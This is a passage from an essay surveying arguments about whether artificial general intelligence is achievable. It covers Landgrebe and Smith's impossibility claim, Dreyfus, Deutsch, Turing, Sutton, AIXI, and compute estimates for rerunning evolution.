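The chip is an imperfect comparison for the brain. Engineers know exactly what a transistor does, and the chip contains only a few kinds. Neurons come in thousands of types, vary within each type and change with experience. Copying a brain wouldn't require a theory of thinking, but it would require a much better understanding of individual neurons than we have now.

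### Does predicting brain activity explain it?

Some researchers are trying to do without a map of the brain's wiring. They train large neural networks on recordings of brain activity until the networks can predict how a brain will respond to something new. Meta's TRIBE v2, described in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026), was trained on more than 1,000 hours of brain scans from 720 people. It predicts responses to videos, sounds and language, including in people whose scans were not in its training data. Another group trained a network on 900 minutes of recordings from the visual cortex of mice. Its artificial neurons responded to new films, and to the direction of lines, much as the real ones did.

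Neuroscientists disagree about what such models explain. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that Brunton and Mineault debated this in *The Journal of Neuroscience*, along with whether understanding a brain requires modelling its body. The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick was sceptical in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026): "You can't explain one black box with another black box." The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* raises a related concern that models with so many parameters may never yield the short, usable principles people expect from science, such as Newton's laws.

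On the other side, Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, accepts that nobody built AI models to explain the brain, but thinks they can help as laboratory animals do. Researchers can alter a model freely and see what changes. This seems right, since an experiment that would take months in a mouse might take seconds in a model. But the result would be only a hypothesis about mice until someone tested it in one.

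For AGI, what the models predict matters more than the dispute. A network that predicted everything a person would say and do, in any situation, could do that person's work even if we learned nothing about the brain from it. TRIBE v2 instead predicts brain scans. Each point in a scan averages over a great many neurons, and a scan of someone reading a tax form shows which regions become active, but not how that person would fill in the form.

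## Could the necessary knowledge be out of reach for ever?

Nobody yet knows enough to copy a human brain, and Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith think nobody ever will. Landgrebe is a mathematician who runs a company in Cologne, and Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. In their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which had a second edition in 2025, they argue that AGI is mathematically impossible by any route. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate the argument and defend it against appeals to physics and to AI systems' test scores. It runs as follows:

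1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. People cannot construct adequate mathematical models of complex systems.
3. Computers run only algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
4. Therefore no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

They use "complex" in a technical sense. The parts of a complex system, and the ways they interact, change over time. The system draws energy from outside, its boundary with its surroundings keeps shifting, and its behaviour is chaotic. It is also non-ergodic, a term from the mathematics of random processes. They contrast complex systems with "logic systems", such as simple machines, whose behaviour engineers can predict from equations.

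Landgrebe and Smith say that the equations, parameters and starting conditions needed to simulate a brain "cannot be obtained". To simulate one from physics alone, for example, someone would have to specify the state of every particle in it and of everything those particles interact with. So even if Deutsch is right that a suitable program exists, Landgrebe and Smith could still be right that nobody can find it. They are strict materialists who don't appeal to exotic physics, and unlike Penrose they don't claim that the brain does anything uncomputable.

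The argument depends mainly on the premise about modelling complex systems. In the 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith support that premise mostly by appealing to non-ergodicity.

### A bet that most players lose

A process is ergodic if the average along one long history equals the average over all possible histories. For example, one person who rolls a fair die 6,000 times will average about 3.5, and so will 6,000 people who roll it once each. In a non-ergodic process, the two averages can differ.

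Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with a bet devised by the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average over all players grows by 5 per cent a round, because

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

But someone who plays for a long time wins only about half the rounds. One win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the growth factor per round is

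√0.9 ≈ 0.949

and the typical player loses about 5 per cent a round.

Suppose a huge number of people each start with $100. After two rounds, a quarter of them have $225, half have $90 and a quarter have $36. The average is $110.25, although three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds, the average is about $13,150, but the typical player has 52 cents and about 86% have lost money. A few extremely lucky players hold nearly all the wealth.

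Anyone who knew only the average over all players would badly misjudge what would happen to a particular one. Landgrebe and Smith think machine learning has a similar weakness. A learning program adjusts itself to make few errors on past data, and its good results are sure to continue only if future data come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of case turns up as often as before. They hold that human life is non-ergodic, so this condition always fails.

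But the bet is easy to model. A coin toss and two multiplications describe it completely, and the calculation above covers both the average player and the typical one. Landgrebe and Smith say that this simple case does not generalise to real complex systems. They may be right, but then something other than non-ergodicity must make real systems hard to model.

### Learning a non-ergodic process

Non-ergodic processes can also be easy to learn. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it for ever. One coin lands heads 20 per cent of the time and the other 80 per cent. Averaged over all possible histories, half the tosses are heads. In any single history, the long-run share is either 20 or 80 per cent, so the process is non-ergodic.

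An observer who doesn't know which coin it is can soon predict the tosses almost as well as someone who does. Each head makes the 80 per cent coin four times as likely relative to the other, and each tail does the reverse. After *h* heads and *t* tails, the odds in favour of the 80 per cent coin are

4^(*h*−*t*) to 1

If four of the first five tosses are heads, the odds are 64 to 1, and the observer should give the next toss a 79 per cent chance of landing heads. Someone who knew the coin's bias would give it an 80 per cent chance.

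Al-Najjar and Shmaya (2014), in *Learning the ergodic decomposition*, proved a much more general result, which covers every stationary process with a finite number of possible outcomes. A process is stationary if the probabilities governing it don't change with time. Every such process is a mixture of ergodic ones, just as the example is a mixture of two coins. Suppose an observer starts with the right probabilities for the whole mixture and updates them correctly as results come in. Then, at almost all times in the long run, her predictions of the next outcome will be nearly as good as if she had known which ergodic process she was watching. *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions* (2013) applies the same idea to machine learning, noting that a learner needs to predict only the component it is "stuck" in, not the average over all of them.

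The theorem shows that non-ergodicity alone can't make a process unlearnable, but it doesn't establish how long the learning takes or how much computation it needs.

Large language models already learn from non-ergodic data, because a document about tax law usually stays on tax law rather than covering every subject people write about. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the kind of document from its opening. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that this explains how a model can learn a new task from its prompt without further training. They trained networks on artificial sequences, some of them non-ergodic, for which they could calculate the best possible predictions. As a trained network received more of a sequence, its errors fell almost exactly as they had calculated. The result applies only to new sequences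 of the same kind as those in the training data.

Landgrebe and Smith also object that a neural network can only approximate a fixed function, a stable rule that links inputs to outputs, and that a non-ergodic process may not have one. In the coin example, the prediction changes with every toss, but the rule for calculating it from the number of heads and tails stays the same. A network that receives the whole history of tosses as its input can learn that rule.

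### When the world changes

In their section on machine learning, Landgrebe and Smith treat non-ergodicity as if it meant that the data a program is used on will differ from the data it was trained on. That difference is a separate problem, called distribution shift.

Non-ergodicity and distribution shift can each occur without the other. If a program trains on thousands of histories that each begin with a random choice between the two coins, and is then tested on a new history that begins the same way, the process is non-ergodic but the data have not shifted. If the program trains on rolls of a fair die that is then replaced with a loaded one, the data have shifted, although rolling either die is ergodic. The two problems are connected when a program trains on only one history, because its data then come from only one of the coins and it may do badly on the other. The remedy is to train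 on many histories, as language models do when they train on text by millions of people.

Landgrebe and Smith's argument from distribution shift is better, because the world does keep changing. A spam filter that works well this year will get worse as spammers change their methods. If the future could differ from the past in any way at all, no method of learning would help either people or machines. People cope because a great deal stays the same. A nurse who moves to another hospital has to learn new forms and equipment, but the patients' bodies work the same way.

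An AGI would therefore have to learn regularities that survive most changes, and keep learning when those regularities fail. Landgrebe and Smith are "confident" that no learning system could stay reliable while its data kept shifting. This is a forecast, and their formal argument doesn't prove it.

They have also argued that nobody could collect enough data to train a machine to converse, because after a few exchanges there are more possible conversations than stars in the universe. The count is right, as the size of Block's lookup table shows, but a learner does not need to see even a large share of the cases. There are nearly 10^40 ways to choose two twenty-digit numbers, and a child who has practised on a few dozen short sums can add any such pair. Children also learn to talk after hearing a tiny fraction of all possible conversations. The number of examples a learner needs depends on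 how regular the subject is and how the learner generalises.

### Prediction and coping

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), the computer scientist William Rapaport doubts that "cannot" is the right word. He distinguishes an epistemic "cannot", which means that nobody now knows how to model complex systems, from a logical one, which means that no method could exist. The proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop establishes a logical impossibility. Landgrebe and Smith claim this kind of impossibility, but Rapaport finds no such proof in their book. It describes the failures of existing methods and cites the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Richard Feynman for the view that the necessary revolution in mathematics will never come.

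Landgrebe and Smith answered that the limit lies in human mathematical ability, which can describe only regularities and probably has a biological basis. They think training doesn't get round this limit, because people also devise the training algorithms. That is a claim about human psychology, and the history of mathematics gives it little support. Nobody had a general method for calculating with continuously changing quantities until Newton and Leibniz invented calculus in the seventeenth century.

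Rapaport also thinks an imperfect model might be enough. In their book, Landgrebe and Smith demand that self-driving cars be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers are far less reliable than that. They replied that their argument doesn't depend on perfection, because nobody understands how even a parrot deals with a new situation, so nobody can imitate this ability at any level of exactness. This answers the charge of perfectionism, but it describes what people don't understand now, which is the epistemic "cannot" again.

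The two sides also disagree about turbulence, the irregular swirling of fluids, which is one of the book's main examples of something mathematics can't fully model. Rapaport asks what it has to do with thinking. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the blood vessels supplying the brain are full of turbulence. But no reliable ability can depend on the exact path of every eddy, or on the noise in a neuron's voltage. Engineers also build aircraft that fly safely through turbulent air, although they can't calculate exactly how the air will move.

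In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Simon replies that a program might be as intelligent as a certain person even if it could never predict what that person will decide. This is much the same as the reply to the objection from chaos. Simon compares such a program to the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine that people used to make real music even though it couldn't reproduce the fine timing of a human drummer.

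Simon also questions how well people cope with complex systems. Nobody can reliably forecast the weather a month ahead, so a sensible traveller packs both sun cream and an umbrella. Most investors fail to beat the stock market. People get by on rules of thumb, which a computer can use too.

Landgrebe and Smith replied that they had never made the argument about coping that Simon criticises. They added that a program can produce output like a complex system's without being one. That is true, but the definition of AGI concerns only the work a machine can do. In 2026 they also objected that even an exact simulation of one brain would not be a model that could predict an open environment. But people can do their jobs even though their brains aren't such models either.

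This is the main difficulty for their position. They say that intelligence is the ability to respond suitably to new situations without preparation, and that brains have this ability. As materialists, they must accept that some physical mechanism produces it. To show that AGI is impossible, they would have to show that people can never reproduce this mechanism or find another that does the same thing. They have given reasons to expect that doing so would be hard, but they have not proved that it can't be done.

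### Skills that nobody can write down

Hubert Dreyfus had an older reason for thinking the necessary knowledge was out of reach. When he published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, most AI researchers were trying to write intelligence down as explicit facts and rules. Dreyfus argued that much of what people know can't be written down this way.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit, and wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall stays up by steering into a curve. If the bicycle leans at an angle θ and moves at speed *v*, the radius *r* of the curve has to satisfy roughly

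1/*r* = *g* tan θ / *v*²

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Hardly any cyclists know this formula, and learning it wouldn't help a beginner to stay upright.

Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, thought that people rely less on rules as they get better at most skills. A learner driver changes gear at the speed the instructor recommends, while an experienced driver changes when the engine sounds right and may be unable to say how she knows. They concluded that a program made of rules would never get past competence.

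Deciding when to apply a rule also takes judgement. Suppose an office program sends a reminder whenever a customer pays late. It shouldn't send one if the customer has just died, or if the invoice was wrong, and these exceptions have exceptions of their own. A programmer could add more rules, but someone would have to judge when those applied. Dreyfus thought people escape this regress because they have bodies, needs and a place in a society, which give them a sense of what matters in a situation. He did not think this background could be turned into a list of facts, since a program would still have to work out which facts were relevant.

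Later experience largely supported him. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand. Its staff entered millions of facts and rules over several decades, but the system never came close to general intelligence.

Trained neural networks avoid the problem because nobody has to write the knowledge down. No one can state a rule that separates every handwritten 4 from every 9, but by the late 1990s banks were using networks that had learned from many thousands of examples to read the numbers on cheques. A computer running such a network follows exact rules for adding and multiplying numbers, but none of those rules describes the shapes of digits. Dreyfus was right that people can't express much of their knowledge as rules, but it doesn't follow that a computer can't acquire the same skills.

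In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, the 1992 edition of his book, Dreyfus accepted that neural networks might acquire skills without explicit rules, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do. He told a story, which may not be true, about a network the army had trained to spot tanks in photographs. The network had instead learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones, because the photographs with tanks had been taken in different weather from those without. Every learning method has an inductive bias, a set of built-in assumptions that make it favour some solutions over others. Dreyfus thought a network would share our bias only if it had similar needs and a similar body.

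This is a serious problem for engineers, but it doesn't prove that artificial general intelligence is impossible. Training data made by people also contain much information about what people find relevant. Millions of captioned photographs, for example, give a network evidence that people care more about tanks than about clouds.

In the second edition of their book, Landgrebe and Smith make a similar argument about practical intelligence, a capacity that works below the level of consciousness and supports other kinds of thinking. They say no training data for it could ever exist. Text leaves out much of what a carpenter's hands can do, but cameras and sensors can record skilled movement, and a robot can produce its own data by practising. Researchers have trained four-legged robots to cross rough ground this way, mostly by letting them practise in simulation first.

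### New uses for an engine block

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), the computer scientist Andrea Roli and the biologists Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argued that algorithms have a limit that living things don't. Their argument concerns affordances, the opportunities for action that an object offers. In outline:

1. General intelligence requires finding new affordances in an open-ended world.
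2. Nobody can list all of an object's uses in advance, or deduce each use from the others.
3. An algorithm can work only with the possibilities that its programmers have defined.
4. Therefore an algorithm can't find truly new uses, and no algorithm can be an AGI.

One example from Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman is an engine block, the heavy metal casting at the centre of a car engine, which can also be used as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight or a tool for cracking coconuts. A paperweight only has to be heavy, while cracking a coconut requires a hard corner, so knowing about one use doesn't reveal the other. The researchers think organisms can find such uses because the need to keep themselves alive gives them goals of their own and makes some things matter to them.

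A program can find a new use for an engine block even if, as is plausible, nobody can list every use. People can use the 26 letters of the alphabet to describe things that nobody has thought of before. Similarly, a robot's cameras and motors have a fixed range of signals, but these are enough for it to see an engine block and push a coconut against the block's corner. If the robot can simulate the collision or try it, it can discover that the shell breaks, even if its programmers never thought of using an engine block as a nutcracker.

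Something like this has happened with real hardware. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell of the University of Sussex described a program that used artificial evolution to design electronic circuits. It made random changes to the connections between transistors, tested each circuit and kept those that did best. The researchers wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One circuit produced its signal by picking up radio waves from nearby computers, with the tracks on the circuit board acting as an aerial. The program had no information about radio waves or about using the tracks as an aerial.

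A defender of the argument could answer that the researchers chose the goal and that the program had no stake in reaching it. That is true, and it distinguishes the program from an organism. But an employer sets many of an accountant's goals, and the accountant still needs intelligence to reach them. A machine that could find new ways to reach the goals people gave it could do that kind of work without having goals of its own.

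## Must we understand intelligence before we can build it?

The evolutionary program at Sussex produced a working oscillator that the researchers had not thought of, and they had to investigate it to understand how it worked. David Deutsch thinks nobody will get general intelligence this way. In his view, physics guarantees that a suitable program exists, but people must understand what general intelligence is before they can write that program. He therefore expects that more data and faster computers won't produce an AGI without a new theory. If he is wrong, people could get the program through training or selection without knowing how it works.

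### Deutsch's demand for a theory

In the 2012 essay that the Oxford Martin School reproduced, Deutsch wrote that AGI research had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. He thought the obstacle was philosophical, and that neither computer science nor neurophysiology would remove it. His case rests on the work of Karl Popper, a philosopher of science who argued that people don't extract theories from observations. They guess at explanations and then look for mistakes in their guesses. In outline, Deutsch argues:

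1. People differ from apes and from existing programs in that they create new explanations.
2. They do this by conjecture and criticism.
3. Nobody can specify a new explanation in advance, since anyone who could do so would already have it.
4. Programmers therefore can't produce this ability by setting a target and adjusting a program until it meets the target.
5. They must first work out how conjecture and criticism create explanations.

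*Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019) argued that AGI researchers would have to stop defining testable objectives and then training programs to meet them. Deutsch used chess as an example. He wrote that chess programs have improved because programmers keep focusing them more narrowly on the moves most likely to lead to checkmate. An AGI could learn to win at chess, but it could also decide halfway through a game to play for the most interesting position, or invent another game.

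In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, hosted by the podcaster Joseph Walker, Deutsch said that nobody in 1900 would have expected the uranium atom to matter to the electricity supply of 2000, so a machine that could consider only the ideas that seemed relevant then would never have invented nuclear power. Pinker, a psychologist, agreed that the machine's knowledge should have no limits, but asked why its goals should have none. Deutsch answered that a creative system has to choose between steam, batteries and sunlight, so it needs values that it can change.

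Pinker's argument is stronger. Steam and sunlight are means of generating electricity, and a machine could switch between them while keeping the goal people gave it. The uranium example is a good reason not to restrict a machine's ideas, but it doesn't show that a fixed goal would prevent the machine from having new ones.

Deutsch has not changed his mind since large language models appeared. In Sana's *The beginning of infinity*, a 2025 podcast interview, he said that they help him write perhaps twice as fast, but that their direction is "almost the opposite" of the one that leads to AGI. He is waiting for a different sign of progress, a book or paper that explains what general intelligence is and why any program with a certain property would have it.

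Deutsch spoke with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on 24 September 2025, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. Altman imagined a future model, GPT-8, that worked out a quantum theory of gravity, which physicists have sought for about a century, and could explain why it chose the problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*.

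OpenAI trains its GPT models to meet testable objectives, which is the method he rejects. If one of them passed Altman's test before anyone had published a theory of creativity, his claim that the theory must come first would be false.

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence summarised one of his talks as "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI." That claim is more plausible on his definition of AGI than on one that counts cognitive work. A program that learns to do accounts and translate contracts has come closer to doing all the work people do, even if it has never explained anything new. But creating explanations is also part of that work, so a machine that could never do it would not meet the strict definition either.

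People sometimes build a technology before they have a theory that explains it. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of heat engines. Nuclear reactors, on the other hand, came only after physicists understood fission. The question is whether intelligence is more like the steam engine or the reactor in this respect.

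### Turing's child machine

Deutsch wrote that creating an AGI would be more like raising a child than like ordinary programming. Turing had proposed a similar idea in 1950, but he did not think the teacher would have to understand the machine.

He started from an estimate of the labour involved. He guessed that a program good enough for the imitation game might need about 10^9 binary digits, and he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty people working for fifty years could therefore just about finish it:

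60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10^9

The programmers would have had to avoid discarding any work, so Turing looked for a quicker method. He suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, which would make the first program fairly easy to write. An experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, change its design and try again. Turing compared the changes to mutations and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected this method to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that would fix it.

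Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". He did not regard this as a defect of the method.

Turing shared some of Deutsch's doubts about rewards and punishments. He noted that if a teacher had no other way to communicate, the amount of information reaching the pupil could not exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A thousand signals that each mean only "good" or "bad" carry at most a thousand bits. Turing therefore also wanted to give the machine instructions in a language. Today's developers mostly avoid this limit by first training a model to predict trillions of words of text, each of which provides a correction.

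The size of the human genome gives a rough estimate of how much mechanism a child starts with. The genome has about 3 billion letters, each carrying at most two bits, so it holds no more than 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes. That is surprisingly close to Turing's figure, though a genome can build a child only inside a living cell that can read it.

Deutsch drew a bolder conclusion from the same source. He argued in 2012 that humans can create explanations and chimpanzees can't, so the information that makes this difference must lie in the relatively few differences between their DNA. He thought it plausible that a single idea stands between us and AGI. But a small change is enough only if the rest of the system is already there. The human differences act on an ape's brain, which can already see, remember, move and learn, and nobody had written a program that could do all of that.

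### The Bitter Lesson

In a 2019 essay called "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power had beaten methods that rely on what researchers know about a subject. The two general methods he meant were search and learning.

In his examples, researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which helps at first. Then progress slows, and a program with less built-in knowledge but more computation overtakes it. Many chess researchers had tried to capture how masters understand a position, but Deep Blue beat the world champion by massive, deep search. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical programs did better than programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, a neural network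 trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs won a major contest in 2012, the year of Deutsch's essay. Its top five guesses included the right label for about 85 per cent of the test pictures, compared with about 74 per cent for the runner-up, which used hand-chosen features.

Sutton's examples are good evidence that researchers often overrate the value of their own knowledge, but weaker evidence that they can do without ideas. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied the same year that the designers of the successful vision networks had built in a human insight, that an object is the same object wherever it appears in the picture. The networks would have needed far more examples to learn this themselves. All of Sutton's examples also have a clear measure of success, such as winning the game or naming the object, so Deutsch could accept them all without changing his position.

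Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, takes a position between the two. In Hindustan Times' *AGI will improve life, but it still several major breakthroughs away* (2026), he said that he had never accepted that larger language models alone would give "real intelligence", and that trying to get there by brute force would take an "astronomical increase" in computation. On this view, more computation can make up for missing ideas, which raises the question of how much someone with almost no ideas would need.

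### AIXI and the price of ignorance

The German computer scientist Marcus Hutter answered this question in 2000 with AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent that starts with no knowledge of its world and learns to do as well as possible in it. In each cycle *k*, the agent performs an action *a*ₖ and receives an observation *o*ₖ and a numerical reward *r*ₖ. It runs for *m* cycles and aims to maximize its total reward.

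The agent assumes that some program is producing what it observes, but it doesn't know which. Let *U* be a universal computer, *q* a program for it and ℓ(*q*) the program's length in bits. A possible history of observations and rewards has the weight

*w* = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*))

where the sum covers every program *q* that would produce exactly this history in response to the agent's actions, so that *U*(*q*, *a*₁…*a*ₘ) = *o*₁*r*₁…*o*ₘ*r*ₘ. AIXI then chooses

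*a*ₖ = arg max(*a*ₖ) Σ(*o*ₖ*r*ₖ) … max(*a*ₘ) Σ(*o*ₘ*r*ₘ) [*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ] × *w*

The round brackets after each "max" and Σ show what that symbol ranges over. In words, the agent keeps every program that agrees with everything it has seen, and gives short programs more weight than long ones. For each plan of action, it works out how much reward each remaining program would deliver and averages these amounts using the weights. It takes the first step of the plan with the highest average, observes the result and starts again.

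Suppose only two programs remain. In one, which is 20 bits long, pulling the left lever gives a reward. In the other, which is 23 bits long, only the right lever does. The shorter program has 2³ = 8 times the weight, so AIXI pulls the left lever. If no reward follows, the shorter program's prediction was false, so AIXI discards it and pulls the right lever next.

No computer can run AIXI. To calculate *w*, it would have to determine which programs eventually produce a given history and which run for ever without doing so, and no algorithm can do this for all programs. A computer could run the programs a little at a time and add up the weights of those that had produced the history. The total would rise towards *w*, but the computer could never calculate how much was still missing.

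Hutter also described a version that a computer could run, called AIXItl. It considers only programs of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* steps per cycle. First it searches all proofs up to a chosen length for programs that provably never overestimate the reward they will earn. In each cycle it runs every such program and follows the one that promises the most. It does at least as well as any program within the limits for which a proof of this kind exists. There are about 2^*l* programs to run, so apart from the initial search, each cycle takes about

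*t* × 2^*l* steps

For *l* = 100, about the information in twelve characters of text, this is more than 10^30 steps even if *t* is 1. A computer performing 10^18 steps a second would need about 40,000 years for each decision. With Turing's estimate of 10^9 bits, the number of steps would have about 300 million digits.

The formula also shows how much knowledge shortens the search. If people already know *k* of the program's bits, they have to search only for the rest, and the computation required falls to *t* × 2^(*l*−*k*). Knowing forty bits reduces it by a factor of about a trillion. If people one day know all the bits, as Deutsch hopes, they won't need to search.

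AIXI also bears on Deutsch's argument about creativity, which is that weighing hypotheses against evidence can only choose among existing guesses. AIXI doesn't need new guesses, because a list of all programs already contains every theory that a computer could express. Creativity might then be a way of finding good theories without working through the list. AIXI's goal is also fixed, but that doesn't restrict which ideas it can use. If programs that involved uranium predicted its observations best, it would use them.

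Two objections limit what one can conclude from AIXI. The first is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in, and so on the choice of universal computer. Translating from one language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits *c*, but this can change the weight AIXI gives a hypothesis by a factor of up to 2^*c*. Enough evidence outweighs this difference when AIXI only has to make predictions, but may never do so when it has to act. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that one can choose the universal computer so that the shortest programs describe worlds where any departure from a certain routine ends all reward for ever. As long as the routine yields a little reward, AIXI sticks to it and never discovers that departing from it would not end all reward. So even AIXI needs a suitable inductive bias, which somebody has to choose.

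The other objection is that AIXI's formula treats the agent and its surroundings as two separate machines that exchange messages. A real agent is made of the same matter as everything else, and its surroundings can damage it. AIXI considers only computable programs but is not computable itself, so none of those programs describes a world that contains it. It might cut its own power cable while exploring, since nothing in its models connects the cable with its ability to think. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant made this a central problem in "Embedded Agency" (2019). An ordinary robot could learn from small injuries, as children do, but not from an accident that destroyed it.

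Scaled-down versions do work. In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues replaced the list of all programs with a much smaller family of prediction rules. Their agent learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and part of Pac-Man without being told the games' rules. Building it required much human knowledge about which prediction rules are useful and need little computation.

### Search with feedback

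AIXItl takes a lot of computation because it learns nothing from near misses. Suppose someone has to guess a message of 20 characters, each a letter or a space. If she hears only "right" or "wrong", she may have to try 27^20 messages, or about 4 × 10^28. If she also hears which characters are right, she needs at most 27 × 20 = 540 guesses.

Training a neural network resembles the second game. The training program calculates how a small change to each of the network's internal numbers would affect its errors, then adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce those errors. Nobody has to know the right numbers in advance, as long as slightly better networks score slightly better.

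Deutsch denies that general intelligence can be approached through partial successes of this kind. In 2019 he imagined a project in which an AI converses with human judges over the internet and gradually improves until it is an AGI. The plan assumes that the longer a judge remains unsure whether the program is a person, the closer it is to being one. He sees no reason to expect this, since a program could get better at seeming to think without getting any closer to thinking. His denial of partial successes is his most important claim, because without them a theory might be the only way to make progress. But he gives little evidence for it, and evolution seems to be a counterexample.

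### What evolution shows

Natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding anything. It keeps what works slightly better, so there must have been a path from worms to people on which each generation was good enough to survive. David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec both concluded that human engineers should be able to do the same. Engineers can plan ahead, borrow from existing designs and select for intelligence directly, none of which natural selection can do.

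In "How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?" (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument. Suppose intelligent life arises on only one suitable planet in 10^30. In a large enough universe it still arises somewhere, and all intelligent observers live on those rare planets and find that they evolved, just as they would if intelligence arose on every suitable planet. Because of this observation selection effect, the fact that we evolved may be very weak evidence about how hard it is for evolution to produce intelligence.

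How serious the problem is depends on which of two disputed assumptions about probability we accept. Under the self-indication assumption, we should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. If one hypothesis puts intelligence on one planet in ten and another puts it on one in a million, the first gets 100,000 times as much support, and most of the problem disappears. But the same assumption would let us conclude from our existence alone that the universe is probably enormous, which many philosophers find hard to accept. Under the rival self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were randomly chosen from the observers who actually exist. In a large universe, the fact that we evolved then hardly favours either hypothesis.

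Shulman and Bostrom therefore looked for evidence that the selection effect doesn't distort. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. Octopuses evolved the ability to solve problems independently of our ancestors, and we would exist whether or not they had. Crows also became clever independently of apes. This suggests that much of the path to intelligence is not especially improbable once nerves exist. But no octopus or crow has developed science, so this evidence doesn't cover the step from apes to people, the step that matters most to Deutsch.

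Timing provides another clue, through a model the physicist Brandon Carter published in 1983. The model assumes that evolution had to pass *n* hard steps, each so unlikely that it would normally take far longer than a planet remains habitable. On the few planets where all the steps happen in time, they divide the habitable period into *n* + 1 gaps of equal average length. Earth has been habitable for about 4 billion years and may remain so for roughly another billion. If that last billion is a typical gap, there are five gaps and four hard steps. Nervous systems are only about 600 million years old, so probably no more than one or two of the hard steps came after them. However, the gaps can't be used to estimate how hard a step was, because a step with odds of one in a million would leave the same gaps as one with odds of one in 10^20.

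In 2019, Deutsch asked whether AGIs might evolve from ape-like AIs in a virtual world. He answered that a successful experiment would be the most immoral in history because of the suffering along the way. He also worried that the creatures might get stuck in a culture that suppressed new ideas, but he doesn't say that rerunning evolution in a computer would fail.

Deutsch's own account of human origins counts against his demand for a theory. He thinks creativity evolved because it helped the young to copy their elders, since nobody can copy a complicated new skill without guessing what each action is for. He rejects the idea that it evolved because inventions were useful, since people invented almost nothing for hundreds of thousands of years. If so, selection for imitation produced the ability to create explanations as a by-product. Deutsch could reply that a language model imitates people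 without guessing their purposes. That may be true, but it would be an argument about the right kind of training and wouldn't show that people need a theory first.

### What it would cost to rerun evolution

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2020 how much computation a rerun might take. She assumed that about 10^21 animals with nervous systems were alive at a typical moment, most of them tiny, and that simulating one of their nervous systems takes about 10^4 operations a second. Over the roughly 10^16 seconds since the first neurons, this comes to

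10^21 × 10^4 × 10^16 = 10^41 operations

As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for training an AI model was about 5 × 10^26 operations, which is smaller by a factor of 2 × 10^14. The computation in the largest training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year. At fivefold growth, the gap would close in

log(2 × 10^14) / log 5 ≈ 20 years

Neither the estimate nor the growth rate is reliable enough to support a strong conclusion. Cotra's figure may be far too high, because evolution did not select only for intelligence. A clever animal can die of an infection before it breeds, and most of the 10^21 animals were worms and similar creatures that were never going to have clever descendants. The figure may also be far too low, because it leaves out the animals' bodies and surroundings, which a simulation would need in some form. Because of the selection effect, we also don't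 know how many attempts it would take. If only one history in a thousand led to people, the expected total would be 10^44 operations. Bostrom's own estimate, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), ranged from 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second for a year, largely because nobody knows how detailed the simulated neurons would have to be.

The growth can't continue for twenty years in its present form, because much of it comes from higher spending. Suppose that a run of 5 × 10^26 operations costs $500 million and that a dollar buys 40 per cent more computation each year. After twenty years, computation would be about a thousand times cheaper, but the run of 10^41 operations would still cost around 10^20 dollars, nearly a million times what the whole world now produces in a year. At that rate, with no increase in spending, closing the gap would take about a century. Chips of the mid-2020s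 perform roughly 10^12 operations per joule, so on them the run would also use more energy than the world now consumes in 150 million years.

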